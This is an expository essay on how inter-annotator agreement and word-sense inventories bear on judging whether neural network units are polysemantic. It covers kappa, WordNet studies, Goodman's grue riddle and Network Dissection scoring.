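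κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each read the same 100 sentences containing "bank". Each labels 80 of them "money" and 20 "river", and their labels match for 90 sentences. Two people choosing at random in these proportions would match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If both annotators had used each label 50 times, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90 matches would have given a kappa of 0.80.

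Merging senses can never reduce raw agreement, because two annotators who chose the same narrow sense will still agree when it becomes part of a broader one, but it can reduce kappa. Suppose two annotators label 100 uses of "bank" as "money", "riverside" or "row" (as in a bank of lights). They agree on 45 cases of "money" and 45 of "riverside". In the other ten, one chooses "riverside" and the other "row", with each annotator choosing "row" five times. Kappa is about 0.82. Merging "money" with "riverside" leaves only the distinction that the annotators couldn't draw. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement rises to 90.5%, so kappa falls to about −0.05.

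### Three lexicographers and 363 hard sentences

Philippov and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on how much the list of senses matters. They started with a standard test set of 4,917 words in context, each labeled with a WordNet sense. To find the labels most likely to be wrong, they ran eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 on the test set and flagged the 363 items where at least six variants disputed the label. Three professional lexicographers then independently reviewed these items, choosing the best WordNet sense for each or saying they could not answer.

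All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the items, and kappa was 0.537. Philippov and colleagues then rescored the same answers on a coarser inventory, which maps 10,412 WordNet senses to 6,505 broader concepts. Two different senses now counted as agreement if they belonged to the same concept. Three-way agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.740. Of the items that had divided the lexicographers, 42.7% became unanimous under the coarser inventory.

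One of these items comes from a report of a court ruling that there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", a basis for belief. The third chose the legal sense because the context was a court. Both readings are defensible, and probably no reader would need to know which was right. But fine distinctions don't always cause disagreement. WordNet separates the concessive and contrastive senses of "however", and all three lexicographers chose contrast for one sentence containing the word.

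The 35.5% comes from about 7% of the test set, selected to favor difficult items, so it does not estimate how often lexicographers agree about English in general. *Measuring Word Meaning in Context* (Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, 2013) reports agreement between about 67% and 79% in earlier projects that used WordNet on less selected material. The lexicographers also saw highlights on the senses that an earlier annotation or the automatic systems had marked as plausible, without being shown which source had marked each one. Their instructions stated that a highlight was not a hint, but the highlights may still have influenced them.

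Some of the rise in agreement would have happened with any shorter list. The lexicographers had an average of 7.7 senses to choose from for each item, and these were merged into 4.2 concepts. The kappa values of 0.537 and 0.740 hardly correct for this, because the calculation pools the senses of all the words into one long list of categories. That makes chance agreement look very unlikely, although someone labeling "evidence" could only choose among the senses of "evidence". Philippov and colleagues therefore recalculated kappa with a separate chance rate for each item, based on its number of options. Average chance agreement was 0.21 with the fine senses and 0.37 with the coarse ones. With this correction, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.60, an increase of 0.17 instead of 0.20.

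They also ran a control that other fields could copy. They merged each word's senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same as in their coarse inventory, and rescored the lexicographers' answers each time. Random merging raised the original kappa by 0.093 on average, while the real inventory raised it by 0.203, more than any of the random ones. Random merging would therefore produce slightly less than half of the improvement on average. The rest depends on *which* senses the inventory merges, so it is evidence about which senses lexicographers find hard to separate.

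The researchers used their own coarse inventory, though they developed it before this study. They work mainly for a company that is building a dictionary for language learners, the sort of purpose Kilgarriff had in mind. They repeated the scoring with three public inventories.

| Inventory | Average classes per word | Kappa for the three lexicographers |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet senses | 5.50 | 0.537 |
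| Coarse Sense Inventory | 4.40 | 0.645 |
| The authors' inventory | 3.34 | 0.740 |
| WordNet supersenses | 2.86 | 0.683 |
| WordNet Domains | 2.74 | 0.575 |

Every coarser inventory gives a higher kappa than WordNet's senses, but the coarsest gives the smallest improvement. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the public inventories share categories between words, which increases their correction for chance. Still, an inventory's size poorly predicts how consistently people can use it.

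### What agreement can and cannot show

If a dictionary gives every word one sense broad enough for all its uses, annotators will always agree, but their labels will carry no information. Kappa is undefined in this case, because observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. A search for the sense inventory with the most agreement therefore needs a further requirement, such as a minimum number of distinctions or a task that the senses must serve.

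People may also agree because they share a habit, and Philippov and colleagues found a clear case of this among language models. On the 307 items for which at least two lexicographers had agreed on a sense, three leading models from different companies agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.932 on the coarse senses. The lexicographers reached 0.805 among themselves. Philippov and colleagues attribute the models' high agreement to shared biases from similar training data. In a phrase about a "negotiation text", all three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers took it to mean the activity of negotiating. Agreement alone would have made each group sure of its answer. Lexicographers also have similar training, which probably explains some of their agreement.

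Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Ide and Wilks argue that it may reflect annotators' lack of skill rather than vagueness in the words. Programs were matching expert labels more than 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. Ide and Wilks suspected that the best programs were imitating the most sensitive annotators. They write that some people are better lexicographers than others and that the task is not "democratic". The 2026 study is evidence that lack of skill isn't the whole explanation, since its annotators were all professionals and still disagreed on most of the hard items. However, the study can't rule out that one of them was usually right.

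Agreement is more informative when annotators can decline to choose a sense. One test sentence expressed the wish that "our political leaders were mute". The only available sense of "mute" was an inability to speak because of hereditary deafness, and all three lexicographers declined to use it. They could tell that the writer meant deliberate silence, although the inventory had no such sense. At least two of the three declined to answer for 27 of the 363 items. Annotators can evidently recognize meanings that the inventory lacks, so a fixed list of concepts for labeling units would benefit from a "none of these" option.

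### Ratings instead of choices

When annotators must choose one sense, two people who understand a sentence the same way may still give different answers. Katrin Erk and two colleagues tested this by asking annotators to rate how well every sense WordNet lists for a word applied to a given use, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical).

*What Is Word Meaning, Really?* (Erk, 2010) gives an example from the first round of this work, a sentence about a question that had "provoked arguments in America" over a literary anthology. All three annotators rated the senses "controversy" and "debate" 4 or 5. If they had been forced to choose one sense, one annotator might have chosen "controversy" and another "debate", and a kappa calculation would have counted this as disagreement, even though they understood the word in much the same way. They did disagree about the sense "statement", which one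 annotator rated 4 and the other two rated 1.

Merging senses such as "controversy" and "debate" would solve the problem if they received the same rating as each other in every sentence. Erk and her colleagues looked for groups of senses like this, but found that annotators combined the senses differently from one sentence to the next. In the larger 2013 study, which had eight annotators per item, annotators again used the whole scale and often gave high ratings to several senses at once. Using coarser senses did not fix this. The ratings were often inconsistent with any division into separate senses, as Hanks's examples would suggest.

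The team behind OntoNotes, another collection of sense-labeled text, grouped senses together and regrouped them whenever annotators agreed on a word less than 90% of the time. This worked for most words, but according to Erk and colleagues, "leave" did not reach 90% even after several attempts.

In a second task, annotators rated how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences, without a list of senses. Their ratings correlated with one another's and with the ratings based on WordNet senses. Erk and colleagues report that the similarity ratings obey the triangle inequality, meaning that if the first use is close in meaning to the second and the second is close to the third, then the first and third can't be very far apart. It is therefore reasonable to treat the ratings as distances and a word's uses as points in a space.

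Rating pairs of uses removes the need for a dictionary, but the results still depend on the annotators. They disagreed about individual pairs, giving ratings of 2, 3 and 4 for two uses of "charge", one about an accusation in a philosophical dispute and the other about a criminal offense. The ratings do describe how the uses relate before anyone has drawn boundaries between them, so one can then ask whether the uses form separate clusters or vary continuously.

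### Words whose uses cluster cleanly

A reader may object that everyone knows "bank" has two meanings. Lexicographers can combine or divide senses as they choose, but a dictionary that used one definition for both the side of a river and a financial institution would be very strange.

Hanks's own data support this objection. In a random sample of 1,000 uses of the noun "bank", he found none where the riverside and the financial institution were equally plausible. Ide and Wilks report that programs can make such distinctions with about 95% accuracy, while distinguishing the full list of dictionary senses remains too hard for both programs and people. "Bank" is two words with different histories and the same spelling, as Hanks would point out, but meanings can be distinct without having different histories. Ide and Wilks mention psychological evidence that some meanings with a common origin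 are just as distinct to speakers.

Dictionaries consistently separate the river sense of "bank" from the financial sense, but they can differ in how many senses they count. They may treat the financial institution and its building as one sense or two, and they can list blood banks separately or treat them as an extension of the financial sense. One dictionary may therefore give "bank" two senses and another six.

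Few words have senses as distinct as those of "bank". McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk (2016), in *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability*, set out to measure where a word falls on a range from clear ambiguity to vagueness. At one end is "crane", which is either a bird or a machine. At the other is "thing", whose meaning comes almost entirely from context. "Paint" lies in between, since people paint pictures, rooms, and murals on the sides of houses.

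McCarthy and colleagues used 45 words, with ten sentences for each. Other annotators had already suggested English substitutes and Spanish translations for the word in each sentence. For "post", the substitutes included "job" and "position" in some sentences, "pole" and "support" in others, and "mail" in still others. The researchers represented each sentence's substitutes as a point in space, so that sentences with similar substitutes were close together, and grouped the points into clusters.

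They then calculated how well separated the clusters were. One measure, the variance ratio, divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, so it is high when the clusters are tight and far apart. Another is how much closer the points lie to their cluster centers when the program may use one more cluster. If the extra cluster brings the points much closer to their centers, the data probably contain that division.

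To check these measures, they used similarity ratings for pairs of sentences. If a word's uses fall into distinct groups, annotators should mostly answer 1 or 5 and agree with one another. If the uses overlap, annotators should give more ratings of 2, 3 and 4. "Post" shows both patterns. Two sentences about fence posts averaged 5.0, while a sentence about a fence post and one about a job averaged 1.0. But the average was 3.0 for a fence post and a goal post, and also for "post marked" and "in the post".

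When McCarthy and colleagues compared words with similar numbers of clusters, better separation tended to go with fewer middling ratings and higher agreement. For the variance ratio, the average correlations were moderate, at −0.48 with the share of middling ratings and 0.37 with agreement, and many of the individual comparisons were too small to be statistically significant. The Spanish translations worked less well than the English substitutes, partly because the program often put all ten sentences into one cluster. The study also used hand-picked words, only ten sentences per word, and substitutes supplied by people. It supports the claim that clean separation can be measured more strongly than it supports any particular formula for measuring it.

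It also reports that the number of clusters that went into these measures did not by itself predict either the middling ratings or the agreement. A word may have many clusters with sharp boundaries between them, or only two with a blurred boundary. The number of senses an inventory lists for a word is therefore a poor guide to whether another lexicographer would arrive at the same list.

How much a sense count depends on the dictionary therefore varies from word to word, and can be estimated for each word. There is no obvious reason to expect units in a neural network to be more uniform. The cat-and-car unit may resemble "crane", since any sensible list of concepts would separate cats from cars. The unit that is active when *x* + *y* is large may be closer to "check", where two descriptions apply at once and neither is wrong. If so, we can't say that polysemanticity is always a property of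 the network, or that it is always a property of the vocabulary.

The comparison with words fails in one respect. A word means what its speakers understand by it, so if competent speakers can't distinguish two senses, there may be nothing further to discover. But a network may treat inputs that no person can tell apart very differently, or treat inputs that everyone can tell apart identically. Agreement among annotators is therefore about the best evidence available for a word's senses, but for a unit it is primarily evidence about the annotators.

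## When different inputs count as one concept

After sorting a unit's inputs into groups, a researcher still has to decide which groups count as one concept. Nearly everyone would separate cats from cars. The decision is harder when the groups are related but distinct, share a spelling but not a meaning, fall under a concept the researcher has no word for, or fit a concept the researcher invented to cover them.

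### Knives, forks and spoons

Gurnee and colleagues describe a basic way to look for polysemanticity, which is to collect the texts that strongly activate a unit and have a program sort them into clusters. A single clear cluster is evidence that the unit is monosemantic, but several clusters are ambiguous. If the clusters share a meaning, as knives, forks and spoons do, Gurnee and colleagues call the unit faceted. If they share none, like dice and poetry, the unit is polysemantic. (Some units in image networks really do respond to dice and poetry, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.)

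Gurnee and colleagues admit that this definition is subjective, because it is unclear what counts as a shared meaning, and they leave formalizing it to future work. The ambiguity matters because whether cutlery was counted as one concept or three determined which of units A and B came out as more polysemantic.

Things can be related without being the same kind of thing. Gurnee and colleagues found several units that activated for the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each unit's activation over every token in the vocabulary, they found that the units responded to anything connected with the sport. A player, a ball and a stadium are different kinds of thing, but they belong to one activity, and most people would probably accept "baseball" or "tennis" as a single meaning. The unit for hockey players, however, seemed to respond to Canada, and it is unclear whether hockey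 and the rest of Canada share a meaning. With enough ingenuity, one can connect almost anything. For example, dice and poetry are linked by Mallarmé's famous poem about a throw of the dice.

We can test a proposed connection by checking whether other inputs that share it also activate the unit. The forum post *what are polysemantic neurons* considers whether the cat-and-car unit might really respond to sleekness. If it did, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too, and they don't. By the same test, a unit that responds to knives, forks and spoons but not to ladles or cake slices is not quite a cutlery unit. However, the test can only reject connections that someone has thought of, and rejecting sleekness doesn't rule out any other connection.

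The test also assumes that people know what falls under the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit that activates on French text, and when they fixed its activation at zero, the model became worse at predicting French and hardly changed elsewhere. But the unit also activates on French names in text that isn't French, and many of their units for programming languages don't respond to comments within the code. They write that proving the French unit is monosemantic would first require answering "what *is* French?"

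The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that sharing a meaning was always a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he proposed that two terms have the same meaning only if they apply to the same things and the corresponding phrases built from them do too. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, but "picture of a unicorn" and "picture of a centaur" apply to different pictures, so the terms differ in meaning. Goodman found that one can construct phrases that separate any two terms in this way, so no two are exactly synonymous. Some terms are closer in meaning than others because only contrived phrases separate them. If he was right, faceted and polysemantic units lie on a scale, and counting the polysemantic ones requires choosing a cutoff.

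### The word "bank"

Ait Hou and Hwa tried to measure how much apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from units that respond to a word such as "bank" regardless of its meaning. They compared the activations that a target word produces in pairs of sentences, chosen so that the word and its meaning varied separately.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) in both sentences | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
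| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

Their sentences came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labeled words with WordNet senses. They tested 407 nouns and verbs, with two senses for each, in nine models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Their main measure of overlap was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

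In all nine models, overlap was higher for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the averages were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Overlap was highest when both word and meaning matched and lowest when neither did.

Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the four conditions in one ratio. They subtract the overlap for synonyms from the overlap for one word with two meanings, then divide by the difference between the highest and lowest conditions. To see what it measures, suppose that sharing a form adds *f* to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds *m*. Then the ratio is

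*R* = (*f* − *m*) / (*f* + *m*),

and the share of the total that comes from form, *f*/(*f* + *m*), is (1 + *R*)/2. In GPT-2, *R* falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the share due to form falls from 87% to about 65%. This assumes that the two effects simply add up, and Ait Hou and Hwa found little interaction between them.

Some of this overlap is present before the first layer. A language model begins by looking up a stored list of numbers for each token, and the list for "bank" is the same whatever "bank" means. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated *R* from these numbers alone and got 0.71 for GPT-2. Because *R* is 0.74 in the first layer, they conclude that the overlap isn't merely inherited from the input. But the difference is small, and from the second layer onward *R* is below 0.71. In BERT and ELECTRA, which read the words on both sides of the target, *R* is below its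 starting value from the first layer onward. The results fit a simpler account at least as well, in which the senses start out together and the network gradually separates them.

They also classified individual units for each word, dividing the difference between a unit's average activations for the two senses by the spread of its activations. They called the unit sense-selective if the result was above 2 and sense-blind if it was below 0.5. In most of the layers they examined, fewer than 1% of units were sense-selective.

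SAE latents have the same problem, although researchers train SAEs partly to get rid of it. Between 18% and 36% of the latents that were active for these words blended the two senses, and a GPT-2 SAE with four times as many latents did no better. Ait Hou and Hwa describe such latents as monosemantic for a word form and not for a concept, but their main example doesn't fit that description. Latent 5132 responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be tracking the form of any one word. If a latent doesn't distinguish the senses of "church", that is evidence that it isn't sensitive to those senses, but not that it responds to the spelling.

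To test whether the units matter to GPT-2, they replaced the activations of 142 units at a time with those units' average activations and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. They did this for 53 words.

| Units replaced | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
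| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing sense-selective units mostly harms the sense they are selective for. But replacing random units changed the figure for sense A by 0.64, more than replacing the units selective for sense A did, so only the 2.62 is clearly larger than the noise. A second measure gave a similar result. GPT-2 favored words that fit the correct sense 73% of the time, and this fell by 8 percentage points without the sense-selective units but by less than 1 without the sense-blind ones.

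The tiny effect of replacing sense-blind units is some evidence against the idea that they represent word forms. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and removing it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions. If the rest of the model relied on sense-blind units to identify the word as "bank", replacing them should have made both senses harder to predict. On average it hardly affected either. Other units may carry the same information, since Ait Hou and Hwa could identify the word about equally well from sense-selective, sense-blind and random units.

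They also found that a few directions account for much of the overlap. In GPT-2 and another model, Pythia-1B, removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, reduced *R* by 37% and 51%. (The separate changes that they list for the two conditions would have widened the gap instead of narrowing it, so the signs are probably reversed.)

All of this depends on WordNet, which supplied both the senses and the synonyms, and even professional lexicographers often can't agree on its finer senses. To guard against this, Ait Hou and Hwa used only pairs of senses that are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy, with a similarity below 0.50 (1 means identical). They report that cutoffs from 0.35 to 0.65 give the same ordering of the four conditions. But the pairs they used all have similarities between 0.10 and 0.22, so lowering the cutoff to 0.35 wouldn't have removed any words, and only the cutoffs above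 0.50 could have changed the result. More reassuringly, they repeated the comparison on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, with a different set of sense labels, and again found more overlap from shared form in all three models they tried.

Whether a unit that responds to the word "bank" is monosemantic still depends on whether the inventory lists word forms or senses. Ait Hou and Hwa argue only that such units shouldn't count as evidence of superposition, which seems right but leaves open how many meanings the units have. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognize. A spelling qualifies, so by their definition the unit has one meaning. If the inventory includes both forms and senses, the researcher must still decide whether to describe the unit by one form or by two senses.

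It is unclear how many published counts would change. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the units it had flagged in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic, which they consider a conservative lower bound. They report that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated flagged units shared a word form, but every word in that dataset was chosen for having several meanings, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text.

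### Concepts without a name

Persian has a word, *tarouf*, for a system of ritual courtesy that English has no word for. A shopkeeper waves away payment that he expects to receive, a guest declines food that she wants, and two people each insist that the other go through the door first. If a language model had a unit that was active in all three situations, an English-speaking annotator might well write down three meanings, while a Persian speaker would write down one. The English label "politeness" would be too broad, because the unit would not be active for "please" and "thank you".

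Conversely, someone whose language has separate words for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates might say that a unit for the English word "gate" has two meanings.

An English speaker can learn what *tarouf* is from a short description, but some concepts take more work. A comment on *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a model that monitors a physical system and has a direction that tracks the system's entropy. A researcher who hasn't studied much thermodynamics sees the activation rise both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and decides that the direction must be polysemantic. Learning the word "entropy" wouldn't help this researcher much without also learning some of the physics.

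Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such cases should be expected. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they recommend inventing new words for what machines represent. Their example is a well-known "sentiment neuron", whose activation matched the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. Calling it that encourages people to assume it tracks what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would instead label it "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out.

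The best evidence they cite for unnamed concepts comes from chess. Lisa Schut and others extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were new to the players, but they could learn them. This is much stronger evidence than a unit's inputs looking odd, because the grandmasters had to apply what they learned to positions they hadn't seen.

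One objection to coining new words is that people can already describe any new concept by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a description may always be possible, but point out that it may be long, and that short words can be combined in ways that paragraphs can't. For example, someone without the word "house" would have trouble with "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient. But if a description is always possible, a missing word needn't keep anyone from understanding a unit, as long as the annotator can write a paragraph and count it as one concept.

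Their own experiments show that a model can learn a new word. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers stored for that word until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of response. One such word made Gemma, a model from Google, produce long answers of a requested length much more often. Without it, Gemma never met the length requirements they tested. Another word made Gemma's answers more varied. Without that word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when they asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9, and 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. With the word, it needed far fewer guesses to find the right number.

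In both of these experiments the researchers taught the model a human concept. They tried to learn a concept from the model in only one experiment, where they trained a word on responses that Gemma had scored highly, to capture what Gemma considers good. When the prompt asked for responses that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively and scored its own responses 3.8 out of 5 on average. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and in one case Gemma refused to supply a recipe for tiramisu. The word captures the model's preferences to some extent, but people already have words for effusiveness and refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has a concept that people lack.

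Appealing to unnamed concepts can also explain away too much polysemanticity, because whenever a unit responds to two unrelated things, someone can say that they are related in a way humans haven't noticed. Hewitt and colleagues partly guard against this by expecting a successful new word to be reusable, informative and learnable by the people who need it. But these are requirements on communication, and a word could meet all of them for a team that discusses one unit every day.

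### A word for "cat face or car front"

Suppose we gave such a team the word "catomobile" for anything that is either a cat face or a car front. Unit 55 would then be monosemantic, if we overlook the cat legs. The concept also passes the test that sleekness failed, because the only catomobiles are the cats and cars that already activate the unit.

It is hard to say which rule this breaks, though most people will feel that it is cheating. Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1955 with his "new riddle of induction", which Buckner (2020) summarizes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Something is grue if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though they make different predictions about emeralds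 after *t*. Yet everyone takes a green emerald as support for only the first claim. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, but naming them does not explain how to identify them.

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists the usual complaints about "grue": it refers to a particular time, it is defined in terms of other predicates, and it picks out an unnatural property. Buckner explains why the first two fail. "Bleen" means blue before *t* or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards", and would make the same two complaints about "green".

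"Catomobile" has the same symmetry. Someone who grew up with the word could define a cat face as a furry catomobile and a car front as one without fur. The rotated two-unit network is an even closer match to grue and bleen. Its activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ are mixtures of the features *f*₁ and *f*₂, and the features can be written as mixtures of the activations with formulas of the same length. The algebra alone therefore doesn't determine which pair corresponds to green and blue and which to grue and bleen.

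Banning the word "or" from definitions doesn't work either, because it would exclude ordinary concepts such as cutlery, which is a knife, a fork or a spoon. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that "grue" was only an illustration, so a rule that excludes only that predicate doesn't solve the riddle.

The riddle applies to unit labels because a label is a prediction. Someone who labels a unit "dog" after seeing ten pictures expects the next dog to activate it. The top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT differed from one collection of text to another. One could cover them with a single concept, "a question about a song if the text is from Quora, and a historical event if it is from Wikipedia". That concept would fit both sets of top sentences, but no one would trust it to predict what activates the neuron in text from a third website.

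"Catomobile" has one advantage over "grue", which is that both parts of it have been tested. Nobody has seen an emerald after *t*, so the part of "grue" that concerns blue emeralds is untested. But researchers have tested unit 55 with both cats and cars, and have good reason to expect the next cat face and the next car front to activate it. "Catomobile" is therefore projectible as a description of this unit, though it doesn't support predictions about anything else. If we learn that some catomobiles purr or need new tires, we learn nothing about the others. "Cutlery" is more widely useful, because someone who learns that the forks are in a certain drawer can make a good guess about the spoons. So whether a concept supports predictions depends partly on what one is trying to predict, and someone who rejects "catomobile" must be thinking of predictions about something other than the unit.

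### Entrenchment, naturalness and simplicity

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and have never used "grue", and he thought this history was the only reason to prefer "green". Buckner calls the conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since the history might be an accident. Applied to unit 55, Goodman's answer means that cats and cars are two concepts because people have long treated them as two, regardless of what the network does.

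Goodman didn't think this made such judgments careless. In early work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that when we judge whether a color we see now is the same as one we saw earlier, we are like absolute monarchs who are sane: "our pronouncements are law, but we use our heads in making them". This is a fair description of how annotators decide that two groups of pictures belong together.

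Entrenchment works poorly for new concepts, however. "Entropy" was new when physicists introduced it in the nineteenth century, and Freiesleben gives "smartphone" as an example of a concept that nobody had a hundred years ago. If a lack of history counts against "catomobile", it would have counted against "entropy" too. This reply therefore keeps researchers from using silly concepts, but it also makes them miss the unfamiliar ones that Hewitt and colleagues want to find.

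Another reply is that green things really are alike and grue things aren't. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave an evolutionary explanation of why people notice this. Creatures that grouped things in ways that allowed good predictions tended to survive, so their descendants see green objects as similar and don't consider grue ones. On this view, the similarity is in the world, and human perception is a rough guide to it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also appeals to the world, arguing that if people choose basic concepts that go "against the grain of the world", they should expect the world to become more cumbersome to describe, and that analyzing language won't change this.

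This is probably what most people have in mind when they say that cats and cars are unrelated, and it explains why "entropy" was a good concept before anyone had used it. But Buckner points out that neural networks show a weaker link between the world's structure and human perception than we might have thought. Tiny changes to a picture that people wouldn't notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and others (2019) trained networks only on images altered in this way and found that they did well on ordinary photographs. The changes therefore contain features that people can't perceive but that are useful for prediction, rather than the meaningless noise researchers had assumed. Removing these features from the training data made networks harder to fool but also less accurate.

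If so, a unit that responds to such a feature may match real structure in the world more closely than the labeler's concepts do, and yet may look like a jumble. Freiesleben suspects that, for prediction alone, there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. He also raises the possibility that human concepts are social conventions, not natural kinds. Buckner is more cautious and notes that some of the features may be artifacts, like lens flares in photographs, which can be useful for prediction without corresponding to anything a scientist would want in a theory. He thinks researchers need a theory of such artifacts before they can tell which features are artifacts and which are not.

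*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts an argument that philosophers use to defend scientific theories. The argument is that a network's accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if its representations didn't at least approximately correspond to entities in the world. This is plausible for a network as a whole but much less so for a single unit. Unit 55 of InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, but the network still classifies images well because it has many other units to tell them apart, so its accuracy is no evidence that cats and cars form one real category.

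The remaining criterion is simplicity. "Green" seems simpler than "grue", and "cat" simpler than "cat or car". One could try to measure simplicity by description length, but in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" takes longer to define. Simplicity therefore depends on who or what supplies the language. If the language is English, it depends on the users again, and an English speaker needs more words for *tarouf* than a Persian speaker does.

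The basic words of the language could also be the activations in one of the network's layers. This is the only one of these replies based on the model itself, but it doesn't always make the familiar concepts the simple ones. In an earlier layer of InceptionV1, cars have their own unit, so "car" is simple there and "catomobile" is a compound. In unit 55's layer, a single activation tracks catomobiles, and telling the cats from the cars takes at least one more.

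## Scores that use a fixed list of concepts

Researchers who label thousands of units fix a list of concepts in advance and have a program find the entry that best fits each unit, rather than debating whether "catomobile" is a proper concept. This at least makes the list explicit, so other people can change it and see how the labels change.

### Network Dissection

This line of work began with Network Dissection, a method David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. They assembled Broden, a collection of images whose contents people had outlined and named. Every concept on its list therefore has a mask, the set of pixels where it appears.

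Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe how the method uses these masks. The program stretches a unit's activation map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels where the activation is among the unit's highest 0.5% across all the images. The marked pixels are the unit's own mask. The program then compares this mask with each concept's mask using intersection over union (IoU),

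IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask),

with the pixels added up over the whole collection. IoU is 1 if the masks coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04. Researchers often keep only the best-scoring concept, in which case no unit can have more than one meaning. Counting every concept above the cutoff would give a measure of polysemanticity.

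Freiesleben finds the IoU cutoff of 0.04 surprisingly low and complains that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Their best example units reach an IoU of only 0.3. In ResNet, which they consider the most interpretable of their networks, only a small fraction of units exceed the cutoff for any concept. About three quarters of the concepts match no unit, and as many as 37 units match "airplane".

IoU is a strict measure, though. Two regions of equal size score only 0.3 when 46% of each lies inside the other, and 0.04 when 8% does. If each covered 0.5% of the pixels and their positions were unrelated, they would score about 0.0025. A score of 0.04 is therefore decent evidence of some connection between a unit and a concept, but poor evidence that the unit detects the concept, because in the equal-sized case 92% of the unit's mask lies outside the concept's region.

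Freiesleben also mentions a result in the method's favor. When Bau and colleagues replaced the channels with rotated mixtures of channels, the mixtures matched the concepts less well. The list of concepts stayed the same, so the list alone can't explain the difference.

The cutoff also limits how broad or narrow a concept can be. Since a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them can't reach 0.04 for any unit. Splitting a concept into narrower ones can leave a unit with no label, as it can under a minimum share. A unit whose mask exactly matches the dogs in the collection scores 1 for "dog" but only 1/30, or about 0.033, for each of thirty breeds of equal area.

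Between these extremes, IoU can favor one level of a hierarchy, which a simple count of concepts can't do. If a unit's mask covers all the knives, forks and spoons in equal areas and nothing else, "cutlery" scores 1, "fork" scores a third, and "thing" scores 0.005. This doesn't establish a correct number of meanings for the unit, because the same reasoning favors "catomobile". If a unit's mask covers all the cat faces and car fronts in equal areas and nothing else, each of those concepts scores a half, and "catomobile" would score 1 if it were on the list.

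### When the right concept is missing

If a unit responds to something that isn't on the list, it may get no label because no listed concept passes the cutoff, or a wrong label because one does.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a list of 1,105 concepts to label units in a network that classifies photographs by type of place. When each label was limited to one concept, the best match for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit responds to sports fields more generally, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields.

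La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, found a worse case. They took a network that identifies species of birds and labeled its units using the images and concepts of ADE20k, which mostly shows scenes such as rooms and streets. Among the best-matching concepts were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. The first of these is higher than any of the example scores that Freiesleben criticizes as weak, so a good score doesn't protect against an absurd label. (The images were unfamiliar to the network too, so the list isn't solely to blame.)

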